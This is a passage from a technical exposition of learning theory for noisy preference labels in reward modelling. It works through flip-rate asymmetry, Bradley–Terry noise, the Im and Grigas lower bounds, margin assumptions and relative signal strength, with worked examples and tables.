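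The guarantee also covers only the choice between A and B, as Proposition 5 makes clear. For any threshold t, η exceeds t exactly when η̃ exceeds t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t). The flip rate drops out only at t = ½. A developer who wants to keep the pairs on which A is better with probability above 0.8 needs a noisy threshold of 0.74 where ρ = 0.1 and 0.56 where ρ = 0.4, so a single cut-off on η̃ would select the wrong pairs. (A later section takes up what this does to the size of the rewards.)

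### How much asymmetry is too much?

When the flip rates differ between the two labels, subtracting one half from the noisy posterior leaves an extra term:

η̃ − ½ = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)(η − ½) − ½(ρ₊ − ρ₋).

If annotators miss A's superiority more often than B's, the extra term pushes the noisy posterior towards B. Theorem 1 of Cannings and colleagues gives the exact point at which this push changes the answer. On a pair where η is not one half and the flip rates sum to less than one, the clean and noisy Bayes classifiers agree if and only if

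(ρ₊ − ρ₋) / [(2η − 1)(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)] < 1.

If A is the better choice, the ratio is positive only when annotators miss A more often than they miss B. The condition therefore always holds when annotators' errors favour the better response. For the recursion pair from earlier, with η = 0.7, flip rates of ρ₊ = 0.2 and ρ₋ = 0.1 give a ratio of 0.36, and the classifiers agree. Raising ρ₊ to 0.4 gives a ratio of 1.5, and they disagree.

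How far the noise can favor the worse choice before it changes the answer depends on how clear the case is. In this table, A is the better choice and ρ₋ is 0.1.

| Clean posterior η | ρ₊ must be below | Largest harmless difference between the rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Annotators can be four or five times as likely to miss a clearly better response as to miss a clearly worse one, and the majority will still choose correctly. When users are split almost evenly, an annotator bias of two percentage points can reverse the choice, but a wrong choice at η = 0.51 adds only 0.02 to the error on that pair.

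Near-ties are also fragile when one response is always better under the developer's standard. In that case η is 0 or 1 on every pair, and the condition is that annotators miss the better response less than half the time. But if two summaries are so close in quality that annotators miss the better one 48% of the time, a further bias of three points toward the worse one makes most annotators choose it. Each such reversal counts as a full error, however close the two responses are.

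The second part of Theorem 1 bounds the cost when the classifiers agree everywhere. Let ρ* < ½ be a limit on the average of the two flip rates on any pair, and let a* < 1 be a limit on the ratio above. Then for any classifier,

clean excess risk ≤ noisy excess risk / [(1 − 2ρ*)(1 − a*)].

For symmetric noise, the ratio is zero everywhere, so a* can be zero and the bound becomes Menon and colleagues' Proposition 4. For the recursion pair with flip rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the denominator is 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.45, so clean excess risk can be as much as 2.2 points for each point of noisy excess risk. With symmetric noise at the same average rate of 0.15, the limit would be only 1.4 points.

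Because 2η − 1 is in the denominator of the ratio, a fixed difference between the flip rates always breaks the condition when η is close enough to ½. Flip rates of 0.15 and 0.1, for example, break it for η between 0.5 and about 0.53, so the bound covers such noise only if no pairs fall in that range. The bound can cover pairs however close they are to a tie if the difference between the flip rates shrinks to zero as η approaches ½. Cannings and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose chance of misdiagnosing a malignant tumour depends on how benign it looks, and whose chance of misdiagnosing a benign one depends on how malignant it looks, so that the two error rates are equal when the signs are evenly balanced.

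Noise that favours the more probable answer can make noisy labels better for training than clean ones. On the recursion pair, suppose annotators record what they think most users want, so that ρ₊ = 0.05 and ρ₋ = 0.4. The noisy posterior is then 0.785, further from one half than the clean posterior of 0.7. Cannings and colleagues calculated the effect of five noise patterns on nearest-neighbour classification, which takes a majority vote among the closest training examples. All five patterns flip 10% of labels at the boundary but differ in how the rates change around it. For large samples, they predicted that the excess risk from noisy labels would range from 0.92 to 1.37 times that from clean labels, and their simulations broadly agreed.

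### Why the learning method still matters

All these bounds depend on the noisy excess risk, which some methods cannot reduce to zero. Cannings and colleagues compared linear discriminant analysis with nearest neighbours and a support vector machine, which separates classes by a boundary with a wide margin. Linear discriminant analysis treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points and calculates a straight boundary from the clouds' centres, common spread and relative sizes. In the test, 90% of cases belonged to one class, and the researchers flipped 30% of labels at random. The lowest possible error rate on clean labels was 7.0%.

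Nearest neighbours and the support vector machine are consistent in this setting, meaning that their clean excess risk falls to zero as the data grow. Linear discriminant analysis is not, although it did best of the three on clean labels. Its limiting error rate is about 8.6%, according to the paper's formula. After the flips, 79% of the examples with the minority label belong to the majority class, which shifts the estimated centre of the minority class towards the majority class. The boundary therefore has the right direction but the wrong position, and the classifier correctly identifies only about 16% of minority cases, compared with 46% for the Bayes classifier.

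If the two classes are equally common, the errors in the boundary's position cancel and linear discriminant analysis is consistent again. Preference pairs in random order meet that condition, so a reward model would avoid this failure. In general, though, flipping labels can make data violate a method's assumptions, even if the best answer on every pair stays the same.

### Noise immunity

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024, *Label Noise*; not the *TASTE* team) call a problem immune to label noise if, for every input, the most likely noisy label is also the most likely clean label. Their theorems cover any number of classes, but the conditions are simple for preference pairs, which have only two.

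If the clean label is certain on every pair, immunity holds when both flip rates are below one half everywhere (Theorem 4). The rates need not be equal. Annotators could fail to pick a better short response 45% of the time and a better long one 5% of the time, and ERM would still learn to pick the better response with enough data.

Earlier work had shown that immunity holds when the two flip rates are equal on each pair and below one half. Zhu and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary if the guarantee has to hold for every possible clean distribution, since the clean posterior η can then take any value (Theorem 5). At η = ½ the noisy posterior is ½ − ½(ρ₊ − ρ₋), so if the rates differ, there are values of η close to one half for which the noisy posterior is on the opposite side of one half from η.

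Zhu and colleagues trained a logistic regression on two overlapping clouds of points under increasing rates of symmetric label noise. Its accuracy on clean labels stayed close to the best possible until the flip rate neared 50%, then fell sharply.

The overall share of wrong labels is therefore a poor predictor of the clean-error floor. If the flips are spread evenly, a dataset with 45% of its labels wrong can have a floor of zero. Group 3 in the previous section had far fewer wrong labels but a floor of five points. The lower bounds in the next section show that no other method is guaranteed to avoid such a floor.

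### The noise that the Bradley–Terry model allows

Theorems about reward models usually assume one of these harmless kinds of noise, often through the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose that every response has a true reward and that the clean label always names the response with the higher one. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and the gap in true reward is Δ = r(A) − r(B), they choose the worse response with probability

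ρ(x) = σ(−|Δ|) = 1/(1 + e^|Δ|).

Under the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards, the probability that a label favors the worse response is the same whether A or B is better, so the noise is symmetric. This probability is 47.5% at a reward gap of 0.1 and falls as the gap grows. Because it is below one half for every nonzero gap, the noisy Bayes classifier always picks the response with the higher true reward. Any guarantee that assumes this model therefore also assumes that the clean-error floor is zero.

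Menon and colleagues show the same connection from the other direction. They start with two classes that a straight boundary separates perfectly, and flip each label with probability 1/(1 + e^|z|), where z is the example's score relative to the boundary. The resulting noisy labels follow a logistic regression model exactly. In a simulation with 5,000 such labels, Isotron classified 99.46% of clean test examples correctly.

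Proposition 4 gives no useful bound here, because the flip rate approaches one half as the gap shrinks, so 1/(1 − 2ρ_max) grows without limit. By a corollary in Cannings and colleagues' paper, the clean excess risk still falls to zero as the noisy excess risk does, but guaranteeing how fast it falls requires a limit on the number of near-ties. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) assume such a limit in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. Under their assumption, the best response beats any given rival with probability at most ½ + t on no more than a share c·t^(α/(1−α)) of prompts. The parameter α lies between zero and one, and a larger α means clearer preferences.

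The paper then bounds the regret, which is the true reward lost by choosing the response that the model scores highest. The regret is at most a constant times the mean squared error of the learned rewards raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). With a squared error of 0.001, and ignoring constants, the bound is 0.1 without the assumption about near-ties and about 0.03 with α = ½. The assumption also rules out prompts on which most annotators prefer a worse response to the best one, because the share of prompts it permits shrinks to zero as t does.

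In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) interpret the formula as describing annotators who each add a personal bias to the true value of each response and pick the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, which is centred on zero, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If it follows a normal distribution, they follow a similar model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In both cases, individual biases may be large, but they do not favour either response on average.

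Under Sun and colleagues' more general assumption from earlier, annotators' accuracy starts at 50% and rises with the true gap in reward. They prove that a model that predicts annotators' choices well enough then also orders responses correctly by true reward. Their numerical guarantee applies only when the model matches more than 85% of annotators' choices and annotators are more than 90% accurate on nearly all pairs. Even a perfect model would not meet the 85% requirement on most of the preference data in the previous section. Nishimori and colleagues assume that the better response wins more than half of clean comparisons and that labels are then flipped at constant rates below one half. They show that RLHF improves the average true reward if the reward model orders every pair correctly.

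Labels can fit the Bradley–Terry model well even when the assumption that these results share is false. Suppose a short response is better than a long one by 0.5 units of true reward, but the extra length adds one unit to the long one's reward as it appears to the average annotator. Annotators then choose the short response with probability σ(0.5 − 1) = 38%, so 62% of labels are wrong. If the long response had been better by 0.5 units, only 18% would have been wrong. When every response gets a bonus for its length, the labels still follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with rewards that include the bonus. A reward model could fit them perfectly and still prefer the worse response whenever its additional bonus for length is larger than the difference in quality.

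## What do the lower bounds prove cannot be learned?

Im and Grigas prove that no training method working from noisy labels alone can always undo a bias such as annotators' preference for longer responses. They also prove an upper bound for plain ERM, and conclude from the two results that ERM is optimal. Both proofs are short enough to follow in full, and checking them changes the constants considerably.

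### An upper limit on the damage

Im and Grigas assume that on every pair the two flip rates add up to at most some number ρ below one:

ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) ≤ ρ < 1.

From here on, ρ means this limit on the sum. If annotators mislabel 10% of comparisons whichever response is better, then ρ = 0.2.

They also assume that changing the label on a pair never changes a model's loss by more than a constant C, which is 1 when the loss simply counts errors (the 0-1 loss). Finally, they assume that every model's average loss on n training labels is within G(n) of its true average, with high probability, and that G(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. Corollary 3.1 then states that, with high probability,

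R(f̃ₙ) − lowest risk in the class ≤ 3Cρ + 4G(n).

The second term disappears with enough data. The first does not, and Im and Grigas call it an irreducible error.

Suppose no model's clean risk differs from its noisy risk by more than Δ. ERM finds a model with almost the lowest noisy risk, and that model's clean risk is at most Δ above its noisy risk. The best model on clean labels has a noisy risk at most Δ above its clean risk. The clean risk of ERM's model is therefore at most 2Δ above the best model's, plus the estimation error.

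Im and Grigas take Δ to be 3Cρ/2. One step in their derivation fails for some flip rates, but the result still holds because a direct calculation gives a smaller Δ. The noisy posterior differs from the clean one by at most ρ, so Δ is at most Cρ, and 2Cρ can replace 3Cρ.

For the Bradley–Terry log-loss, changing the label changes the loss by the size of the reward gap, so C is the largest gap the model can produce. If the largest gap is 5, the published bound is 15ρ. A model that gives every response the same reward has a log-loss of 0.69, so the bound is uninformative once ρ exceeds about 0.05. If the gaps have no limit, there is no finite C and the theorem does not apply. The lower bound is for the 0-1 loss, which the rest of this discussion uses.

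### Two worlds with the same labels

Theorem 2 covers every method that turns n noisy labels into a classifier. For each method and each n, there is a problem satisfying the assumptions on which the method's expected excess risk is at least ρ/16.

The proof uses three inputs, a, b and c. Response A is certainly better on a, response B is certainly better on c, and either could be better on b. For example, b could be a question about a tax form with a two-sentence answer (A) and a full-page answer (B). Some users are better served by the short answer and others by the long one, and the clean label records which answer is better for the given user.

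The proof then describes two worlds. In the first, the short answer is better with probability 1/(2 − ρ). When it is better, annotators wrongly choose the long answer with probability ρ/2, but when the long answer is better, they always choose it. The second world is the same with the two answers swapped. With ρ = 0.4, the average results of 1,000 comparisons are as follows.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
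|---|---|---|
| Clean labels favouring the short answer | 625 | 375 |
| Clean labels favouring the long answer | 375 | 625 |
| Flipped labels | 125, from short to long | 125, from long to short |
| Noisy labels favouring the short answer | 500 | 500 |
| Correct choice | Short | Long |

The flip rates on a and c are the same in both worlds, so the training data have the same distribution. Any method therefore picks the short answer with the same probability p in both worlds. It is wrong with probability 1 − p in the first and p in the second, and one of these is at least one half. In the introductory example, where η was either 0.6 or 0.4 and the labels were clean, 101 labels made it nearly certain which, but here even a billion labels would split evenly in both worlds.

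A wrong choice on b raises the error probability on that pair by |2η − 1| = 0.25. Im and Grigas let b make up three quarters of all pairs, so the expected excess risk in the worse world is at least 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 9.4 percentage points. Their formula gives 2.5 points for ρ = 0.4. Most of the difference arises because they use a general inequality in which the two error probabilities sum to at least one third, although the sum is exactly one when the data are identical. They also round the increase in error from a wrong choice down from ρ/(2 − ρ) to ρ/2.

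This type of argument is older than the literature on instance-dependent noise. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls it the method of induced distributions and illustrates it with a theorem by Kearns and Li. In their theorem, an adversary can replace a random fraction of the training examples, both inputs and labels. The adversary replaces them with copies of one rare input, each with the wrong label, until right and wrong labels for that input are equally common. If the fraction is ε/(1 + ε) or more, no learner can then guarantee an error below ε. For instance, if the adversary controls 10% of the examples, no learner can guarantee an error below 11.1%.

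Kearns and Li's adversary must be able to change inputs because each input has only one correct label. Diochnos contrasts this adversary with noise that affects only labels, where learning remains possible at flip rates arbitrarily close to one half. Im and Grigas's annotators also change only labels, at rates well below one half, but even the clean label on b is uncertain.

### Why easy check questions do not help

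Developers often test annotators on questions with known answers. In the theory, an input whose clean label is certain is called an anchor point, and a and c are anchor points. If the flip rates were the same on every pair, these two points would be enough to correct the labels. Suppose annotators choose B on 20% of comparisons where A is certainly better, and choose A on 10% of comparisons where B is certainly better. Then η̃ = 0.1 + 0.7η everywhere, and a pair on which 45% of annotators choose A is an exact tie in the clean labels, so a developer could pick A whenever more than 45% of annotators chose it.

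In Im and Grigas's construction, the flip rates on a and c carry no information about those on b. Annotators could answer every check question correctly in both worlds and still favor either response in the tax-form pair.

Without anchor points, even constant flip rates can prevent a learner from determining the clean Bayes classifier. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (Bakshi and Maity, 2023) studies a learner who knows how common each clean label is but not how often each one flips. It proves that noisy labels determine the clean Bayes classifier only when there are two equally common classes. In that case the learner can pick A wherever η̃ exceeds the overall share of noisy labels favouring A.

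In a simulation with two overlapping clouds of points, a logistic regression reweighted by the frequencies of the noisy labels matched one trained on clean labels once it had 2,500 examples, provided the classes were equally common. When one class made up 35% of the data, a gap between the two remained even in large samples.

Putting preference pairs in random order makes the two classes equally common, as the result requires. But the result also requires constant flip rates, so it does not cover the tax-form pair.

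### How close is ERM to optimal?

Im and Grigas write that ERM "achieves the optimal excess risk bound". Their upper and lower bounds are both proportional to ρ, so in that sense no method improves on ERM by more than a constant factor. But that factor is large. For the 0-1 loss, the upper bound approaches 3ρ, which is 48 times the lower bound of ρ/16.

The upper bound is also weak in absolute terms. Tossing a coin on every pair gives an excess risk of at most 50 points, because the coin is wrong half the time. The bound of 3ρ reaches 50 points at ρ = 1/6, which corresponds to symmetric flip rates of 8.3%. Above that level, the theorem doesn't guarantee that ERM does better than a coin toss.

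A tighter bound follows from the formula for the noisy posterior. The bound and the constants derived from it below are an original calculation and not a published result. Doubling the formula from the previous section gives

2η̃ − 1 = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)(2η − 1) − (ρ₊ − ρ₋).

Suppose that A is the better choice on a pair and the model picks B. The cost in clean risk is 2η − 1, and rearranging gives

2η − 1 = [(2η̃ − 1) + (ρ₊ − ρ₋)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

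The first term in the numerator is at most the cost of picking B in noisy risk, the second is at most |ρ₊ − ρ₋|, and the denominator is at least 1 − ρ. The same holds with A and B exchanged, and pairs on which the model is right cost nothing. Averaging over all pairs,

clean excess risk ≤ (E|ρ₊ − ρ₋| + noisy excess risk) / (1 − ρ).

With enough data and a flexible model, the noisy excess risk falls to zero, leaving only E|ρ₊ − ρ₋|/(1 − ρ) in the bound. This term depends mainly on how unequal the flip rates are. When the noise is symmetric, the term is zero and the inequality becomes Menon and colleagues' bound. Cannings and colleagues also give a version of their theorem for when the clean and noisy Bayes classifiers differ. In that version, the extra term is the noisy Bayes classifier's excess risk.

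In the invented population with three groups of comparisons, the flip rates add up to at least 0.49 on average. Im and Grigas's proof works with this average as well as with the maximum, but tripling it gives a useless bound of at least 147 points. Most of the average comes from groups 1 and 2, where the noise is symmetric and harmless.

When the new bound is applied to each pair with its own flip rates and capped at one, it is zero for groups 1 and 2 and one for group 3, where 70% of annotators choose the long wrong answer. Group 3 makes up 5% of pairs, so the bound for the whole population is five percentage points, which equals the lowest possible clean error.

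### The worst case, to within a factor of two

Since |ρ₊ − ρ₋| can't exceed ρ, the clean-error floor for ERM with a flexible model is at most ρ/(1 − ρ). Changing the two worlds gives a matching lower bound. Im and Grigas use only half of the noise their assumption allows on b, and a quarter of their pairs are a or c. Suppose instead that b makes up nearly all pairs and that annotators miss the better answer with probability ρ but, as before, never make the opposite mistake. The noisy labels still split evenly if the better answer has a clean probability of 1/(2(1 − ρ)), which is possible for any ρ up to one half.

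With ρ = 0.4, the clean posterior is 0.833 in one world and 0.167 in the other. A wrong choice raises the error by ρ/(1 − ρ) = 0.667 above the lowest possible, and every method chooses wrongly at least half the time in one of the worlds. Any method's worst-case excess error is therefore at least ρ/(2(1 − ρ)). Anchor points don't change this bound, because they can be arbitrarily rare.

| Limit on the sum of flip rates, ρ | Published lower bound, ρ/16 | Sharper lower bound, ρ/(2(1 − ρ)) | Sharper upper bound for ERM, ρ/(1 − ρ) | Published upper bound, 3ρ |
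|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3 points | 2.6 | 5.3 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 12.5 | 25 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 120 |

The 48-fold difference shrinks to a factor of two, the same factor that separates Zhu and colleagues' bounds for preference pairs. ERM's error can come arbitrarily close to its upper bound. For example, if η is 0.83 instead of 0.833 and annotators miss the better answer 40% of the time, only 49.8% of labels favour that answer. With enough labels, ERM learns to pick the other answer every time, which puts its error 66 percentage points above the lowest possible.

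For ρ above one third, ERM's worst case is worse than that of random guessing. A method that knew ρ and η̃ could halve ERM's worst case by randomising on contested pairs. It would pick A with probability ½ + (2η̃ − 1)/(2ρ), capped at 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.4 and a 60–40 split among annotators, it would follow the majority three times out of four. Its worst case would be exactly ρ/(2(1 − ρ)), and no method can have a lower one.

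Few developers would want such a rule, because it contradicts the majority on many pairs where the majority is right. But its existence means that ERM is optimal only in its dependence on ρ, since ERM's floor is, in the worst case, twice the lowest possible.

### The role of near-ties

Im and Grigas present their lower bound as holding even for well-behaved clean data, because it allows for the margin assumption that is common in classification theory. Like the assumption that Luo and colleagues make, it limits the share of near-ties:

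P(0 < |η − ½| ≤ t) ≤ C₀tᵅ for every t > 0.

A larger α means fewer near-ties. For example, if η is spread evenly between zero and one, the condition holds with α = 1 and C₀ = 2.

The original two worlds put three quarters of all pairs on b, where η is only ρ/(2(2 − ρ)) away from one half. Im and Grigas infer that the margin assumption holds because this distance is positive, but it holds only if C₀ may depend on ρ. With α = 1, C₀ has to be at least 6 for ρ = 0.4, about 74 for ρ = 0.04 and about 750 for ρ = 0.004. As the noise gets weaker, the pairs on b get closer to ties, which the assumption is meant to exclude.

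If C₀ is fixed, the floor shrinks faster than ρ. In *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) study classifiers that estimate η and pick the answer the estimate favours. They prove that, under the margin assumption, such a classifier has excess risk at most 2C₀ε^(1+α), where ε is the largest error in the estimate. The noisy Bayes classifier uses η̃ as its estimate. Since η̃ is always within ρ of η, the classifier's excess risk is at most 2C₀ρ^(1+α). With α = 1, halving ρ cuts this bound to a quarter.

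Weak noise can reverse the choice only on near-ties. By the calculation above, noise with limit ρ can reverse a pair only if η is within m = ρ/(2(1 − ρ)) of one half. At most a share C₀mᵅ of pairs are that close, and reversing a pair raises the error on that pair by at most 2m, so the noisy Bayes classifier's excess risk is at most 2C₀m^(1+α). Two worlds that each put a share C₀mᵅ of pairs on b give a lower bound of half that amount, provided that C₀mᵅ ≤ 1. The floor is therefore of order ρ^(1+α) when ρ is small.

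The next table shows the effect when α = 1 and C₀ = 2. In each range, the lower figure applies to any method and the upper one to ERM with a flexible model and unlimited data.

| ρ | Worst-case floor, no margin assumption | Worst-case floor, fixed margin assumption | ρ/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5–25 points | 3.1–6.3 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 5.6–11.1 | 0.6–1.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 2.6–5.3 | 0.14–0.28 | 0.31 |
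| 0.01 | 0.5–1.0 | 0.005–0.010 | 0.06 |

In the last two rows, ρ/16 is higher than the most that ERM can lose, so it can't be a floor that persists with unlimited data under these margin conditions. (At any fixed n, every method can fail on a problem with far more distinct pairs than labels, but this happens with clean labels too.) Theorem 2 supports a floor proportional to ρ only when near-ties are allowed to be as common as its construction requires.

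How much this protects depends on what the clean label means. If it records which answer suits a randomly chosen user, many pairs may be near-ties. If it records a matter of fact, η is zero or one on every pair, so there are no near-ties in this sense and noise with ρ below one half is harmless.

When ρ is at least ½, however, the margin assumption no longer helps. An answer could be certainly right in one world and certainly wrong in the other, while half of the annotators choose the wrong answer in both. Every method then has an expected excess risk of at least 50 points in one of the two worlds.

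### What the worst case means for one dataset

*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) argues that the usual worst-case (minimax) theory misdescribes practice because it lets the hardest problem change with the number of examples, n. A developer instead collects more data from a single source. In the paper's noiseless setting, the worst-case error over all problems falls no faster than 1/n, yet for any finite set of candidate classifiers the error on each single problem falls exponentially. As *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) explains, it is much harder to prove a lower bound for one distribution that stays difficult at infinitely many sample sizes.

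This criticism largely does not apply to Im and Grigas's construction, because neither of its two worlds depends on n. At every sample size, a given method does badly in at least one of the two, so in at least one of them it does badly at infinitely many sample sizes. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not fix this.

The theorem rules out any guarantee that excess risk will be below ρ/16 in both worlds, and it rules out using the labels to find out which world is real. It does not imply that a reward model trained on a particular dataset has an excess risk of at least ρ/16, because only one of the two worlds is real. In the first world, a developer who always preferred the short answer to the tax question would make no avoidable error on it. The noise in a real dataset may also be symmetric, in which case the floor is zero whatever ρ is.

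The labels can still narrow down where noise might have reversed the majority preference. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise*, prove that a large enough majority identifies the better choice if the flip rates have known upper limits. If annotators mislabel B as A with probability at most u, then A is the better choice wherever η̃ exceeds (1 + u)/2. A corresponding rule holds for B. With a limit of 0.4 on both rates, a majority above 70% is always right. Cheng and colleagues train on the pairs that pass these thresholds and obtain new, reliable labels for a sample of the rest.

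By the same reasoning, the formula for the noisy posterior limits the excess error to (ρ − |2η̃ − 1|)/(1 − ρ) when the majority is wrong on a contested pair. For ρ = 0.4, this limit is 0.67 on an evenly split pair, 0.33 at a 60–40 split and zero at 70–30. Averaging it over all of a dataset's pairs, counting those outside the contested range as zero, gives an upper limit on the floor for that dataset, which is often far below the worst case.

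But a developer would need several votes on each pair to calculate the floor, because an agreement rate is not enough. Lv and colleagues' rate of 71.4% fits both of the extreme patterns described earlier. If the experts split 82.7 to 17.3 on every pair, noise with ρ = 0.4 could not have reversed any of them, and the floor would be zero. If they were unanimous on 42.8% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, the same noise could account for a floor of up to 38 points.

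A developer would also need to know ρ, which can't be determined from the votes alone, however many there are. Any set of noisy posteriors could also have come from perfectly accurate annotators, if the clean posteriors were the same. An even split on the tax question could mean that annotators lean towards the long answer, that they lean towards the short one, or that users are evenly divided. Distinguishing between these explanations requires information beyond the noisy labels, such as clean labels on some of the contested pairs.

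## On which pairs does the unavoidable error lie?

Im and Grigas's limit on the flip rates is the same for every pair, so it can't distinguish pairs where noise only slows learning from pairs where it reverses the answer. In *Label Noise*, Zhu and colleagues assign each pair a relative signal strength (RSS), which measures how much of the clean preference remains in the annotators' labels.

### One number per pair

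For a choice between two responses, the definition reduces to

RSS(x) = max{(η̃(x) − ½) / (η(x) − ½), 0}.

If A is better with probability 0.9 and 70% of annotators choose it, the noisy posterior is 0.2 above one half and the clean posterior is 0.4 above, so the RSS is their ratio, 0.5. If only 45% of annotators choose A, the ratio is negative and the RSS is zero. The RSS is zero whether 55% or 99% of annotators choose the wrong response, because with enough labels ERM picks the wrong response in either case.

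The RSS can also exceed one. When annotators recorded what they thought most users wanted, the recursion pair had a noisy posterior of 0.785 and a clean posterior of 0.7, so its RSS was 1.4. When the clean posterior is exactly 0.5, Zhu and colleagues set the RSS to infinity because neither choice is wrong.

Dividing the earlier formula for η̃ − ½ by η − ½ shows that, when the RSS is positive, it equals (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)(1 − a). Here a is the ratio in Cannings and colleagues' condition for the clean and noisy Bayes classifiers to agree. For symmetric noise, a is zero and the RSS is 1 − 2ρ(x). The denominator in their bound, (1 − 2ρ*)(1 − a*), is therefore a lower limit on the RSS across all pairs, so a single pair with an RSS near zero makes the bound useless.

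A general measure of distance between the clean and noisy labels could not replace the RSS, because it doesn't show whether the noisy majority is wrong. One such measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a pair with η = 0.55 and η̃ = 0.45, the divergence is only 0.02, but the noisy majority is wrong and the RSS is zero. The divergence is larger, at 0.33, for a pair with η = 0.95 and η̃ = 0.6, even though the noisy majority is right.

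Zhu and colleagues give an example with three possible labels in which the noisy probabilities closer to the clean ones in KL divergence have the slightly lower RSS. With three labels, the RSS divides the top noisy label's lead over each rival by the corresponding clean lead and takes the smallest ratio. The clean probabilities are 5%, 70% and 25%. Noisy probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% give a KL divergence of 0.03 and an RSS of 0.67, while noisy probabilities of 25%, 70% and 5% give a KL divergence of 0.32 and an RSS of 0.69.

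### From noisy risk to clean risk

The RSS is useful because of an inequality that holds for any classifier f, however it was trained, and any threshold κ > 0. If f picks the less probable clean answer on a pair, its clean risk on that pair rises by |2η − 1|.

Suppose first that the pair's RSS is above κ. The annotators then lean the right way, so f has also picked their less popular answer, at a cost of |2η̃ − 1| in noisy risk. An RSS above κ means that |2η̃ − 1| is more than κ|2η − 1|, so the clean cost is less than the noisy cost divided by κ. On every other pair, the clean cost is at most one. Averaging over all pairs gives

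clean excess risk ≤ P(RSS ≤ κ) + (noisy excess risk) / κ.

This is the oracle inequality. It holds for every κ, so the smallest right-hand side is also a valid bound, although finding the best κ requires knowing the posteriors, which are unknown. Cannings and colleagues had proved a similar inequality for problems in which the clean and noisy Bayes classifiers agree. Zhu and colleagues' version drops that assumption, and its first term includes the pairs on which the two classifiers disagree.

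In the invented population with three groups, the RSS is 0.6 in group 1, 0.1 in group 2 and 0 in group 3. With the threshold κ = 0.5, groups 2 and 3 fall below it, and the bound is 0.20 + 2δ, where δ is the noisy excess risk. With κ = 0.05, only group 3 falls below it, and the bound is 0.05 + 20δ. The last column of the table is calculated directly for a model that makes its mistakes where they most increase the error on clean labels.

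| Noisy excess risk δ | Bound with κ = 0.5 | Bound with κ = 0.05 | Largest possible clean excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 30 points | over 100 | 23 |
| 2 | 24 | 45 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 21.6 | 21 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 20.4 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 20.1 | 6 | 5.5 |

The two bounds cross near δ = 0.008. Above that level, the better bound counts all the near-ties in group 2 as errors, because a model with that much noisy excess risk may get all of them wrong. Below it, the better bound falls towards five points as the model learns group 2. It never goes lower, because more labels only reinforce the wrong answer in group 3.

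However, the model learns group 2 slowly. If δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, reducing it from 5 points to 0.05 takes 10,000 times as many comparisons. A developer could easily mistake errors on these pairs for permanent ones.

The inequality is loose partly because it counts a full error for every pair below the threshold, even a near-tie in the clean labels, where picking the wrong response adds almost nothing to the expected error. For a flexible model with unlimited data, the clean-error floor is the average of |2η − 1| over all pairs, counting pairs with positive RSS as zero. This floor equals the share of zero-RSS pairs only if one response is certainly better in each of those pairs.

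### The limits for any method and for ERM

Zhu and colleagues' theorems cover all problems in which at most a share ε of pairs have an RSS of κ or less. With two possible labels, Theorem 1 states that every learning method has, on some problem in this class, an expected clean excess risk of at least

ε/2 + Ω(1/(κ√n)),

where Ω means "at least a constant times". Theorem 2 states that plain ERM has an expected clean excess risk of at most

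ε + Õ(√(V/n)/κ),

where V is the VC dimension of the model class and Õ means "at most a constant times, ignoring logarithms". The upper bound follows from the oracle inequality and a standard limit on ERM's noisy excess risk.

The ε/2 comes from another two worlds with identical labels. A single preference pair makes up a share ε of the data, and every annotator chooses A. In one world A is certainly better, and in the other B is. Any method is wrong on this pair at least half the time in one of the worlds. Im and Grigas limited how noisy each pair could be, whereas this class of problems limits how many pairs can be badly affected and allows every annotator to be wrong on those pairs.

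On the other pairs, the annotators' margins are too small for n labels to settle every pair, and the clean margins are larger by a factor of about 1/κ. Each wrong guess therefore adds about 1/κ times as much error on clean labels as on noisy ones. When κ is below one, the published construction gives one input a clean probability above one, so it needs a small repair. The result holds again if that probability is set to one and n is at least of order V/κ².

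Zhu and colleagues attribute the factor of two between ε/2 and ε to whether the learner knows which pair is suspect. The learner in their construction knows this and can toss a coin on that pair, which limits the loss to ε/2 in both worlds. ERM follows the annotators and loses ε in one of them. Zhu and colleagues note that knowing the low-RSS pairs in advance is unrealistic.

The gap closes if a method cannot tell which pairs are suspect, though the argument for this is not in the paper. If annotators are unanimous on 100 equally common pairs but wrong on five chosen at random, contradicting them on any given pair would be a mistake 95% of the time. A method therefore does best by agreeing with them on every pair, which gives an average error of 5%. The same reasoning works for any ε up to one half when κ is below one. No method can therefore guarantee a worst-case excess risk below ε, so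 ERM's floor is the lowest possible for this class of problems.

The upper bound also assumes that the model class contains the noisy Bayes classifier, so some model in the class must reproduce the annotators' majority choice on every pair, including any bias towards length or confidence. A reward model that gives each response a single number can't do this if the majorities form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Theorem 2 does not require the class to contain the clean Bayes classifier.

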